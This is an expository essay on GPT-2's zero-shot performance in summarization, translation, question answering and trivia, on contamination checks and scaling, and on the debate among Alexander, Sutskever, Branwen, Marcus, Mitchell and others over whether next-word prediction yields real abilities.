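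In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers removed "TL;DR:" and left everything else the same. The average fell to 15.03. Without the hint, GPT-2 continued the article, and its sentences had less in common with the highlights than random sentences did. The 6.4-point difference shows that the hint changed what the model was doing, from continuing the article to something like summarizing it, but not that the model summarized well.

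To test translation, Radford and colleagues filled GPT-2's prompt with lines of the form "english sentence = french sentence", ending with a new English sentence and an equals sign. They had the model continue with the most probable token at each step and took the first sentence it generated as the translation. They do not report how many example pairs they used.

GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list that a program had compiled without any translated text. From French into English, it scored 11.5 BLEU and beat several 2017 systems that had also learned without translated pairs, but it was far behind the best such system in 2019. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score into English to the model's command of the language. A model that writes good English can produce a plausible sentence with part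 of the meaning even if it recognizes only some of the French words.

GPT-2's sample translations fit this explanation. One French sentence is about a man whose free hernia operation would allow him to work again. GPT-2 translated it into nearly normal English, but wrote that an "operation gratuity" would "not allow him to travel". The model seems to have confused *gratuite* ("free") with "gratuity" and *travailler* ("to work") with "travel", and it also added the "not". The translations into French are much worse. An English sentence about John Kerry addressing a conference by video link became a passage in which a minister *a été vide*, "has been empty".

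CoQA tests question answering through conversations about short texts from several fields. Later questions often depend on earlier ones, and some are as short as "Why?". The researchers gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation up to that point, and "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 F1, matching or beating three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. This was its best result on the four tasks, but a fine-tuned version of BERT came close to the human score of 89.

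Radford and colleagues examined some of the answers and found that GPT-2 often relied on simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. One of their examples uses a passage about the Olympic torch relay, which went up Mount Everest. When asked whether the relay climbed any mountains, GPT-2 answered "Everest", while three of the four human answers were "yes". A person might well answer "Everest", but so would a program that just looks for the name of a mountain. An F1 of 55 could come from a mixture of such shortcuts and better reading, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

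Natural Questions is a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The prompt gave GPT-2 example questions with short answers but no document to consult, so any facts had to come from the model's weights. GPT-2 gave exactly the expected answer 4.1% of the time. Systems that first search for a relevant document got 30 to 50%. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions as GPT-2. He claimed 17 correct answers, but the scoring accepted only 14.

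The model's probabilities helped predict when its answers were right. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it answered 63.1% correctly. The paper lists its 30 most confident answers, of which 22 are right, with an average probability of 59%. The wrong answers tend to be close to the subject. Asked which state is on Montana's western boundary, the model answered "Montana", and asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it named Janet Yellen, a former chair. It evidently associated the right topics and often the right type of answer, but sometimes failed to use the relation the question was about.

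### Why translation surprised the researchers

Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages from WebText, GPT-2's training data, so they did not expect the model to translate French. When it did, they checked the filter by running a language detector over the 40 GB of text. It found only 10 MB of French, about 500 times less than earlier projects had used to train translation systems without translated pairs.

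Even so, the remaining French included some unusually helpful passages. The filter removed foreign-language pages, but an English page can quote French and explain it. The paper prints several examples from WebText, including these two:

- "I hate the word 'perfume,'" Burr says. "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'"
- "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", translated to English: "Patented without government warranty".

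Other examples come from a news report about a politician's French post, a description of a conversation between two men, and a discussion of how French forms questions. Each contains a French expression, its English meaning, and usually a phrase such as "in French" that connects them. A model can better predict the next word of such a page if it can translate at least a little. The core of the researchers' theory about all four tasks is that the web is full of accidental demonstrations, and a large enough model learns from them to predict text.

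The examples make the result easier to understand, but the paper doesn't report how many such passages WebText contained or how the model scored without them. It also doesn't make clear whether the language detector judged whole pages or shorter passages. If it judged whole pages, the 10 MB would mostly be French pages that the filter had missed, and the French quotations on English pages would be in addition to the 10 MB.

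### Examples in the prompt and the meaning of "zero-shot"

OpenAI called all these tests "zero-shot". In its announcement, OpenAI defined the term as meaning that the model had not trained on any data specific to the tasks and was tested on them only in the final evaluation. Radford and colleagues defined it as meaning that the network's weights and structure stayed the same from one task to the next. The tests were zero-shot by either definition, but the translation prompts included example translations, and the Natural Questions prompts included example questions with answers.

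Brown and colleagues pointed out the ambiguity in a footnote the following year. The older use of the term is correct in that nobody updates the weights, they wrote, but a model that sees demonstrations in its prompt is "not truly learning from zero examples". They sorted tests by the number of demonstrations instead:

- **zero-shot** means that the prompt has an instruction and no examples
- **one-shot** means that it has one example
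- **few-shot** means that it has as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3

In these terms, GPT-2's translation test was few-shot, assuming that "example pairs" means more than one, and so was the Natural Questions test. Summarization was zero-shot in both senses, since the prompt held only the article and a short hint. CoQA is harder to classify. Each test item includes the earlier questions and answers because a question like "Why?" makes no sense without them, but they also show the model what an answer should look like.

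GPT-2's translation result was described as "zero-shot", but the prompt included a few example pairs of sentences. These were too few to teach a model French, so whatever vocabulary GPT-2 used for new sentences must have come from WebText. But the pairs did show it which task to perform, which languages to use and where to stop. The researchers included them to help the model "infer that this is the desired task". Radford and colleagues published no translation score for a prompt without examples, although they did test summarization without the "TL;DR:" cue. For GPT-3, a single example raised the translation scores by about 7 points on average, so the examples may have mattered a good deal for GPT-2 as well.

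Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model uses such examples to learn a task on the spot or to recognize one it met in training. For French translation, recognition seems more likely because the web pages contained demonstrations.

### Overlap with the training text

To check for contamination, Radford and colleagues recorded every sequence of eight consecutive words in WebText, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and measured what share of each test's eight-word sequences also appeared there. They stored the WebText sequences in Bloom filters, compact data structures that can produce false matches but never miss a real one. The chance of a false match was at most 1 in 100 million.

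The test sets of common next-word prediction datasets overlapped with WebText by 1% to 6%, with an average of 3.2%. They overlapped with their own official training sets by 5.9% on average, so the overlap with WebText was no worse than what researchers already accepted. Only one of the 273 pronoun problems appeared in WebText in a context that gave away the answer. On LAMBADA, excluding every passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

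About 15% of CoQA's news passages were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. The researchers estimated that overlap raised its score on the whole test by 0.5 to 1 point. CoQA's questions and answers could not have been in the training text, since CoQA came out after the last pages in WebText. None of the 30 questions that GPT-2 answered most confidently in Natural Questions appeared in WebText, although the facts behind the correct answers presumably did.

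The paper gives no overlap figure for the translation or summarization tests. Some overlap is likely for summarization, because many of the test articles come from CNN, as do CoQA's news passages. But prior exposure can't have helped much, since the summaries barely beat random sentences. The missing figure matters more for translation, where scores of 5 and 11.5 BLEU are low enough that a few memorized sentences could make a difference.

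The researchers also looked for memorization in GPT-2's output. Given the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in WebText, GPT-2 could recite the rest. But this was unusual. When they gave it the beginnings of web articles it had not seen, most of its continuations shared less than 1% of their eight-word sequences with the training text. For the articles' real continuations, the median was 2.6%. GPT-2 thus repeated less of WebText than human writers did through chance, quotation or common phrases.

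### Scores rise with model size

All four models trained on the same text, so comparing them shows the effect of size alone. Larger models generally did better on every task. On Natural Questions, always giving the most common answer for each type of question gets 1% right. The smallest model, which was the size of the first GPT, did no better than that, and the largest answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly. According to Radford and colleagues, the models began to beat trivial methods at question answering and translation only once they were large enough.

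The GPT-2 researchers describe the improvement as "log-linear", which means that each doubling in model size adds about the same number of points. This is only roughly true on LAMBADA, where the paper gives the accuracy of all four models as 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%. The gain per doubling was about 6 points between the first two models, 4 between the next two, and 3 between the last two. The researchers called the trends on the other tasks noisy, and four models provide few points for fitting a curve.

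The largest model could still have learned more from its training text, WebText. Its error was about the same on pages it had trained on and pages it had not, and its error on unseen pages was still falling when the researchers stopped training. They regarded the task scores as a research result and wrote that the model was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. In the announcement, OpenAI predicted that performance on the same tasks would improve with more computing power and data.

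## The view that prediction produces abilities as a side effect

OpenAI's researchers explained both results by suggesting that a model trained only to predict text will learn whatever helps it predict, and that some of what it learns turns out to be useful for other things. Other writers soon took this explanation further. If it is right, the way to get more abilities is to train larger predictors on more text instead of building each ability separately.

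### From representations to tasks

In 2017, OpenAI wrote that its researchers had been exploring whether a model could learn good representations "as a side effect of language modeling". They wanted to reduce the need for labelling, which people do on a large scale only for important problems such as translation or self-driving cars.

OpenAI's post calls the phenomenon a general property of certain large predictive models, but later suggests only that "there exist settings" in which such models learn excellent representations. The review model is one example, so it supports only the weaker claim.

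By 2019 the claim covered performing tasks as well as representing text. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would "begin to learn to infer and perform" the tasks that people demonstrate in text, since doing so helps to predict the text. A system built for one task estimates P(output | input). A general system has to estimate

P(output | input, task)

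because the same article could call for a summary, a translation or an answer to a question. Builders had often specified the task through the system's design, for example with a separate output network for each one. But words can specify it too. A 2018 system called MQAN had learned from examples written as a single sequence, such as an instruction to translate into French, an English text and its French translation.

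MQAN's builders assembled examples specifically to train it. The GPT-2 researchers hoped that the web already contained enough such examples. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the variety of the data "causes this simple goal to contain naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks", as quoted in Interweave Consulting's *GPT-2* (2019), a blog post from the following month.

### The argument, with an example in bits

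The same argument lies behind both versions of the claim. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some fact that the text does not state outright helps to predict how the text continues.
2. Training changes the network's weights in ways that lower its prediction error.
3. A large enough network can compute the fact from the text so far.
4. Therefore, a large enough network will learn to compute it.

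An invented example shows how much a hidden fact can be worth. Suppose that five reviews in six are favourable, and that at some point in each review the next word is either "great" or "awful". In favourable reviews it is "great" with probability 0.9, and in hostile ones with probability 0.1. A model that ignores sentiment can do no better than to predict "great" at its overall rate,

P("great") = 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.77

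which gives it an average error at that word of

−0.77 log₂ 0.77 − 0.23 log₂ 0.23 ≈ 0.78 bits

A model that knows the sentiment has an average error of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the knowledge saves about 0.31 bits each time such a word comes up.

The model isn't given the sentiment, though, so it has to infer it from earlier words. Suppose the review has already used one word of this kind, chosen with the same probabilities. If that word was "great", the review is almost certainly favourable, and the probability of a second "great" rises to 0.88. If it was "awful", the probability falls to 0.39. The average error at the second word is then 0.62 bits. A model that uses only the last opinion word therefore achieves about half of the possible reduction in error. Training can gain at most the other half from a better estimate of sentiment, one that combines evidence from the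 whole review.

The first premise is hard to dispute for sentiment in reviews, since real reviews offer many more clues and many more words to predict. It also helps explain which abilities the models had. Sentiment helps predict product reviews, but the exact meaning of a caption about a sea turtle almost never does, which fits the 2017 model's strengths and weaknesses. The model's poor result on MPQA, the other test of opinions, fits less well.

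The premise is less useful for predicting what a model will learn next. Almost any ability would help predict some text, so without an estimate of how much each ability helps, the premise can explain nearly any result afterwards but rules out very little beforehand.

### From what a network can compute to what it learns

Training lowers prediction error because people designed it to, but the error is an average over every symbol, so a single fact usually has a tiny effect on it. The 2017 model's total error was roughly 515 bits for a review of average length. In the invented example, knowing the sentiment saves 0.31 of those bits, or 0.06%, and learning to spell a common brand name could save as much.

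More data helps with this problem because, as the text grows larger and more varied, widely useful facts improve prediction more relative to trivia. Saving 0.31 bits per review comes to about 25 million bits over 82 million reviews, whereas knowing how to spell a brand name helps only in reviews that mention the brand.

Training can also miss a benefit that comes too late. The review model's training corrected its weights by tracing each prediction error back through at most 256 bytes of text. If information in the opening of a long review helped predict only its last sentence, training could not directly strengthen the connection.

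The third premise, that a large enough network can compute the fact, is true of a great many facts if the network has access to the relevant text. But it only means that suitable weights exist. Training improves the weights in small steps, so it may end with the network using a shortcut that gives most of the benefit of computing the fact.

A chess experiment with GPT-2 shows the difference. When people write a chess game as a list of moves, the hidden fact is the position of the pieces, which is very useful for predicting the next move because it determines which moves are legal. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, from early 2020, describes how Shawn Presser trained GPT-2 further on written games and had a chess program within a week. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and says he plays chess only very occasionally, beat it in 26 moves.

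The program was good at openings. It lost its queen because Alexander's clumsy first moves happened to resemble a well-known opening, the Indian Game, and it gave a standard reply in a position where that reply was a mistake. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had trained GPT-2 on poetry and folk tunes and worked with Presser, pointed out that it is hard to reconstruct the position from the list of moves every time. The ability to play chess was not a side effect here, because Presser chose the games to produce it. One game is little evidence, but the mistake is what one would expect from a model that had learned common sequences of moves better than it had learned to track the board.

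The argument concerns only what a model learns in order to predict. A model may compute a fact and still not use it on request, as GPT-2's need for hints such as "TL;DR:" showed.

### The best possible predictor

The GPT-2 paper has a more formal argument, which applies to text laid out like MQAN's training examples, with the task first, then the input and then the output. A language model's error on such a sequence counts every symbol, while a supervised system's error counts only the symbols of the output. Averaged over many sequences, the error at each position is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each symbol follows the preceding text. A model that matches these frequencies everywhere has the lowest possible error on every symbol, including those in the output, so the global minimum for predicting the whole sequence is also a global minimum for the task. The reverse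 does not hold, since a system could predict the outputs perfectly and the rest of the sequence badly.

The proof is sound, but it applies to an ideal predictor. A network of limited size has to compromise, so it might become worse at French if that made it better at English, which is far more common in the text. Training a network of the same size only to translate would not reward that tradeoff. The proof also covers only openings that occur in the text. If nobody on the web ever writes an English sentence followed by an equals sign and its French translation, even a perfect predictor of web text could continue such a sentence and equals sign in any way.

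A perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes, so its output would not always be correct. Under Alexander's chess post, a commenter called Gurkenglas observed that GPT-2 was only predicting how the game would continue, not trying to win. If its opponent played badly, it might continue the game as one between two bad players and play badly too.

Radford and colleagues acknowledged the largest gap in the argument, which is whether training can reach the minimum in practice, and called the setting "slightly toy". In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision. The paper gives no figures for these experiments. They also called the move from such neat sequences to ordinary text "a large step", because text on web pages is rarely labeled with the task that comes next.

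The researchers cited a 2016 study by Jason Weston as a precedent for learning directly from ordinary language. In that study, a system learned to answer questions by predicting what its teacher would say, without any reward for right answers. But they thought dialogue was too restrictive a source, and that the web offered far more text without anyone having to talk to the machine.

GPT-2's error on unseen pages was still falling when training stopped, so it was a long way from the minimum. Its poor translations therefore don't refute the argument, which allows for poor performance in a model that predicts imperfectly. For the same reason, its successes give the argument only limited support. They show that a model can learn some tasks well before its predictions are ideal, but not which tasks will follow or how much more training they would take.

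### Scott Alexander on GPT-2 and the brain

Alexander, a psychiatrist, made the best-known popular case for the view in two essays published within days of OpenAI's announcement in February 2019. In the first, Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he wrote that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world". He compared GPT-2 to the brain, which on one theory is constantly predicting its next sensory input. Someone who keeps hearing chirps may arrive at the concept of a bird because it helps predict whether the chirping will continue, whether a winged animal is nearby, and whether shooting an arrow at the animal will stop the noise.

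Alexander's evidence was GPT-2's writing. Given an opening sentence about Legolas and Gimli fighting orcs, the model produced a story that added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and in which the heroes won and made speeches about the battle. The story was inconsistent about whether there was one Ring or two. Alexander thought it resembled a dream, and suggested that a dreaming brain, like GPT-2, keeps predicting with nothing outside to correct it. He said he did not fully understand the neuroscience, and also offered a simpler explanation, that perhaps any bad prediction machine sounds like this.

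In his other example, a school essay on the American Civil War, Alexander saw "a rudimentary understanding of how the Civil War worked". The essay mentions slavery, states' rights and the Confederate flag, but it also credits Thomas Jefferson with a remark about the Constitution that John Adams made in 1798. As it often did when answering general questions, GPT-2 linked the right topics and the right sort of person, but it got the relation between them wrong. The sample doesn't show whether GPT-2 had some understanding of the war or only a good sense of which names and phrases go together.

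The second essay, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, replied to a machine-learning researcher who had told Alexander that GPT-2 merely blends up the internet and serves "a slightly unappetizing slurry of it". In the SSC Podcast reading of the blog essay (2019), Alexander answers that people do the same. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, a better one changes some words, and the best one keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism. In his view, GPT-2 differs from a person in how finely it blends its material.

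If Alexander is right about people, every author also only matches patterns, so this is no objection to GPT-2. That does not show that GPT-2 blends finely enough to have ideas, and he readily granted that it was much worse at this than a human brain. He claimed that the model has "faculties", such as counting from one to five or turning a phrase into its acronym, which nobody taught it and which arise from predicting words. He thought that reason is another faculty, which such systems do not have yet but could learn.

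To support this, he imagined giving a predictor nearly unlimited data and computing power, then prompting it with "P != NP", the unproven conjecture that some problems are not easy to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The data would contain many proofs, and the simplest model that could predict the next step in any of them would probably have the same structure as mathematics. That model could then "predict" a proof of the conjecture one step at a time.

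The thought experiment shows that predicting text can, in principle, require real mathematics. But it assumes unlimited resources, which removes the gap that Radford and colleagues had conceded between the best possible predictor and one that people can train. Many people have written arguments that P differs from NP, and all of them have failed so far, so an excellent predictor of human writing might well continue the prompt with another flawed attempt.

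Interweave Consulting summarized Alexander's thesis as saying that all intelligence is predictive modelling, so continuing to develop systems like GPT-2 would lead to general intelligence. The blog's author disagreed, arguing that the brain has separate parts with different structures, presumably because they do different kinds of processing. He expected artificial networks to develop the same way. He also thought that a writer who wants to influence human affairs must have interests of their own, which GPT-2 lacks.

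### Sutskever's later statements

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both OpenAI papers, made a similar case in March 2023 in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after the release of GPT-4. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network trained to predict the next word accurately in many different texts learns "a world model". He argued that to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, the network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text", even though it may look as though it is learning only the correlations.

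A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because it can store a symbol to which it gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. Sentiment is an easy case of what Sutskever had in mind. The process that produces a review includes a customer who is pleased or annoyed, and a model that represents this can store the review in fewer bits. "Some representation" of this process could mean one number for the customer's attitude or a detailed picture of the customer, and much of the disagreement about GPT-2 was over how detailed its representations were.

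Sutskever also cited the sentiment unit in an interview as a sign that larger models begin to capture meaning, according to a summary on the website Summify. Radford and colleagues similarly suggested in 2017 that such features result from sufficient capacity, data and computing time, but their sentiment scores all come from a network of one size. The comparison of the four GPT-2 models was better evidence of the effect of size.

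If abilities come from predicting human writing, they might stop at the human level. Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility in another interview (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). Sutskever rejected it, although he agreed that, on the surface, a model that learns to imitate people seems able only to copy them. He expected the approach to go "really, really far", but thought general intelligence would quite likely take a somewhat different form.

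### Does lower error bring any particular ability?

Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3, gives the fullest version of the argument and one of the clearest statements of what is wrong with it. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. According to *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, the hypothesis behind GPT-3 was that language is so diverse that a model already has to adapt to predict it well. The ability to learn would then also be a side effect of prediction.

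Branwen defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that once people have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. To explain why, he describes what a model learns as its error falls, using rough figures that don't describe any particular model.

| Error, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
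|---|---|
| 8 | nothing; every byte is equally likely |
| about 5 | how often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | which words exist, plurals, punctuation |
| below 3 | which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | enough about word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1–2 | pronouns and genre; a few sentences at a time sound human |
| about 0.7 | as much as people use when they guess the next character |

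The later steps contribute very little to the average error. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit over the sentence's 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes such as calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Two models could therefore have almost the same average error while only one of them keeps track of who is alive. A model could also make up the difference by memorizing more names and dates. Karpathy and colleagues had seen something like this in 2015, when most of the gain from a much larger network came on characters that simple counting could also have predicted.

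Branwen had long shared these doubts. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but compared it to a magic trick. He thought there might not be enough text in the world for a model to distinguish subtle patterns from noise, or that a model might keep absorbing surface details and facts without learning anything deeper.

Branwen's reply is that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned how often the letter "e" appears, that pattern can't reduce its error any further. As the easy patterns run out, the remaining error comes more and more from places where a person would use logic, knowledge of the world or an understanding of other people. Branwen put the gap between models and people at predicting text at more than 0.4 bits per character, and that gap included everything the models still got wrong.

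Branwen also answers the worry about memorizing. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first memorizing takes less space. But no network can store every sum on the internet. With enough examples, the method takes less space than memorizing, and the network may then switch to it suddenly. Branwen suspected that GPT-3 had made this kind of switch in learning from examples, and that GPT-2 had been too small, or had not trained for long enough, to make it. He presents this as a conjecture and does not test it.

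The reply is convincing for a model that predicts *every* text as well as a person does, which is the condition Branwen states when he asks how anyone could deny that such a model understands. An average of 0.7 bits is a weaker condition. Machines are good at recalling names, quotations and dates, so a model might match the human average by being far better than people at recall while still being worse at reasoning.

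GPT-3 itself persuaded Branwen. Its error had fallen about as far as the trend in smaller models suggested, and new abilities had appeared with the drop. The trend did not show which abilities to expect, or at what level of error. Branwen knew of no one who had predicted, in numbers, that they would appear at the level where they did.

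## The view that the abilities were weak or came ready-made in the data

GPT-3 settled Branwen's doubts, but in 2019 many people who knew the field thought OpenAI's results showed much less than it claimed. They objected that GPT-2's abilities were too poor to count, and that people had already put the tasks into the training text, so the model had copied a pattern without discovering anything.

Either objection could be right without the other. A commercial translation system translates well, but it learned to from sentence pairs that people wrote. A child who invents a clumsy method of long division has a weak ability that nobody supplied. Better scores would therefore answer the objection that the abilities were weak, but not the objection that they came ready-made in the data.

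### Low scores without task training

Sceptics could take most of their case from the GPT-2 paper. Radford and colleagues conceded that the model was far from usable on these tasks and that there were "undoubtedly many practical tasks" on which it was no better than random. Its news summaries barely beat three random sentences from the article. They compared even worse with the article's first three sentences. Copying those requires no model and gives an average ROUGE score of 31.55, about ten points above GPT-2 and only 1.2 below the best specialized system.

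One of GPT-2's records also depended on a filter the researchers added. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, its accuracy was at first 52.66%, below the previous record of 59.23%, which was set under different rules. Many of its wrong answers could have continued the sentence but not ended it, so the researchers filtered out very common words, and accuracy rose to 63.24%. The filter was a crude way of applying a fact GPT-2 had not used, that the missing word was the last one.

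The usual reply is that a low score means something different when a model has had no training for the task. A score of 55 F1 would be poor for a system trained on 127,000 questions and answers, but a language model that reaches it without studying any had some of the ability before anyone tried to teach it. OpenAI made a similar argument in its announcement, admitting that the scores were far from the best but taking them as a sign that unlabelled text could help with such tasks. Even on summarization, GPT-2 averaged 21.40, not far below the 23.99 of an older type of network trained for the task.

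This reply works only if GPT-2 scored higher than a method that requires no understanding of the task. It is convincing for questions about a passage and for translation into English, where GPT-2 matched or beat several systems built for those tasks. It is weak for translation into French, where replacing words one at a time worked slightly better, and for summaries, where the effect of adding "TL;DR:" is better evidence than the score.

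### Constantin on skimming

Much of the excitement about GPT-2 came from its stories and articles, which nobody had scored. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand and acknowledged that it usually took a few tries to get a good one. About half the samples were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects.

Sarah Constantin argued in a blog post, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, that even the chosen samples held up only when skimmed. She would not have guessed from skimming that a machine had written them, but she found absurdities everywhere when she concentrated. In a mock news story about the discovery of unicorns, the animals are named for their distinctive horn but have four horns in the next sentence. In a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, scientists rebuild his brain using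 a sample from his chest, and a human brain measures one and a half cubic centimetres. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws.

Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person, "against humans on autopilot". She drew on Robin Hanson, a professor who uses "babbling" to mean talk that relies mostly on which words tend to go together. Hanson thought most of his students learned little more than this, because they usually got exam questions wrong when they had to understand how the ideas fit together. Constantin suspected that machine learning could match people's effortless pattern recognition but generally not their deliberate reasoning.

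Her argument weakens the case that Alexander based on the samples. In the Legolas story that impressed him, she noticed that the morning mist clears as the day turns to dusk. But her argument doesn't apply to the test scores, because programs computed them by comparing GPT-2's output with reference answers, without judging its style. She was also only one attentive reader with a handful of texts. One commenter on her post found GPT-2's incoherence obvious and said that human writing online rarely had the same fault.

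### Marcus's trophies and cookies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks that start with little built-in structure, tested GPT-2 on simple scenes and described the results in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. When he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". When he wrote that he had put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". He also tested a simple deduction, writing that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. GPT-2 continued that Peter "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight".

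Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2's sentences were nearly always grammatical, that it usually kept to the topic and the characters, and that it handled typing errors, all without anyone writing rules for it. After "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it supplied "Greek", and it also gave the expected languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. He then tried five places he thought would be rarer in the training text. GPT-2 gave the expected language only for Figueres, in Spain. For Mykonos, the result was "fluent Creole". In his view, GPT-2 could predict that the name of a language should come next but was unreliable about which one. It got about 20.6% right on a pilot benchmark he had presented a month earlier.

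The places are a weaker test than they seem. Marcus counted GPT-2's answers of Spanish for Cleveland and Trenton and English for Hamburg as failures, but they are reasonable predictions of what a person would write. People from Cleveland have little reason to mention that they speak fluent English, while someone from Hamburg might well mention it. Only "Creole" is clearly bad. The model also chose its words partly at random, and Marcus noted that its answers varied wildly from one trial to the next, so one continuation per prompt shows that GPT-2 could fail but not how often it did.

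Sutskever had told *The New Yorker* that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus's larger claim, made in reply, was that "prediction does not equal understanding". He objected that people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted, including almost everything interesting they hear. He argued that comprehension depends on working out what has happened. A listener who hears about the third trophy updates the count of trophies on the table, which takes more than knowing that a number comes next.

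The objection shows that someone can understand without predicting well, which doesn't contradict Sutskever's claim that nothing could predict perfectly without understanding. Marcus's trophy example doesn't refute that claim either, because "five" is also a bad prediction. A better predictor would give "three" a high probability, and to do so across many such scenes it would need some way of keeping count. Marcus's examples are good evidence that GPT-2 had no reliable way of keeping count in 2019, but they don't show whether more training on prediction would produce one.

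### Mitchell on world models and giveaways

In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described trying a version of GPT-2 about half the size of the largest. It wrote that boiling water "turns into iced water". OpenAI had already listed mistakes of this kind, such as fires burning under water, as occasional "world modeling failures". Mitchell thought this was too mild, and that GPT-2 had no world models at all. She meant the knowledge that lets a reader of "Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot" picture the needle, expect a slight ache, and know why Susan went.

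A model with poor knowledge of the world would also make such mistakes, so the boiling water example doesn't show that GPT-2 had no such knowledge. Mitchell had better evidence from problems with ambiguous pronouns, on which GPT-2 had set a record of 70.70%. One such problem asks who "they" are in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators". Since GPT-2 picks whichever noun makes the sentence more probable, it could choose correctly just because "lions" and "predators" often appear close together. Mitchell reports that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tested GPT-2 on new problems without such clues, and its accuracy fell to 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

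This is more damaging than a list of GPT-2's worst scores because it concerns one of its best. The new problems may also have been harder in other ways, so the missing giveaways may not explain the whole drop. But a person who understood the original sentences would still have done better than chance on the new ones.

### The same tests on later models

These specific failures did not last. Branwen and another writer retried Marcus's prompts on GPT-3 and reported that it handled them well, and by 2026 leading models could answer such questions easily. Models after GPT-3 were also trained in ways other than predicting text, so their success is not due to prediction alone, but GPT-3 was trained only to predict text when it came out.

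In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander described a cycle in which critics find a trivial task that a model fails, conclude that the task requires true intelligence, and then see a larger model do it within months or years. Marcus replied, as Alexander quotes him in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He and Ernest Davis had reached much the same verdict in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), writing that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". They designed their questions to be difficult and dropped those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly, so their list of failures does not show how often the model failed.

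Mitchell's point about giveaways has held up better than the predictions that models would keep failing. A correct answer still doesn't show how a model reached it, so a test has to rule out shortcuts before anyone can credit the model with the ability being tested.

### nostalgebraist's reply

In a September 2019 article, Marcus wrote that deep learning had no direct way of handling compositionality, the construction of a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts. In late 2019, before Marcus published the trophy example, a blogger called nostalgebraist responded to the article, complaining that scholars of language were judging GPT-2 only as a step towards artificial intelligence and ignoring it as evidence about language.

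nostalgebraist turned Marcus's own earlier work against him. In a book from 2001, *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus had examined 21 neural networks that were meant to model the English past tense. He found that the ones that did well had come close to implementing a rule such as "add -ed", sometimes without their designers realizing it. He had concluded that one should ask what a network computes, whether or not its design looks like a set of rules. By the same standard, nostalgebraist argued, the lack of visible rules in GPT-2 settled nothing.

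GPT-2 wrote long, well-formed sentences in many styles, far beyond what language programs could do in 2001. Either it had compositionality in some hidden form, or a great deal of good writing doesn't require compositionality, which linguists had not expected. Both would be important discoveries about language.

In reply, nostalgebraist conceded much of what Marcus and Mitchell said, agreeing that GPT-2 had no common sense and did not know that words refer to things. A reader of the post supplied a grammatically faultless example, in which GPT-2 wrote that a dog has as many legs as a man "but has fewer legs than a gorilla". But nostalgebraist disputed the step from "it doesn't understand" to "there is nothing to learn from it". The argument is strong on that point, since grammar and style are abilities too, and GPT-2 was not poor at them.

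About a year later, nostalgebraist still thought GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language but withdrew other parts of the post. The post had exaggerated how far the new designs followed Marcus's advice. He had wanted researchers to build detailed knowledge into their networks, and Transformers have no such knowledge built in. The post had also suggested that the Transformer's structure was specially suited to language. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 made this less likely, since the same design worked on images and mathematics, and older designs might have caught up with enough data and computing power. nostalgebraist admitted including some of the claims for their emotional or aesthetic appeal.

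### Demonstrations that people had already written

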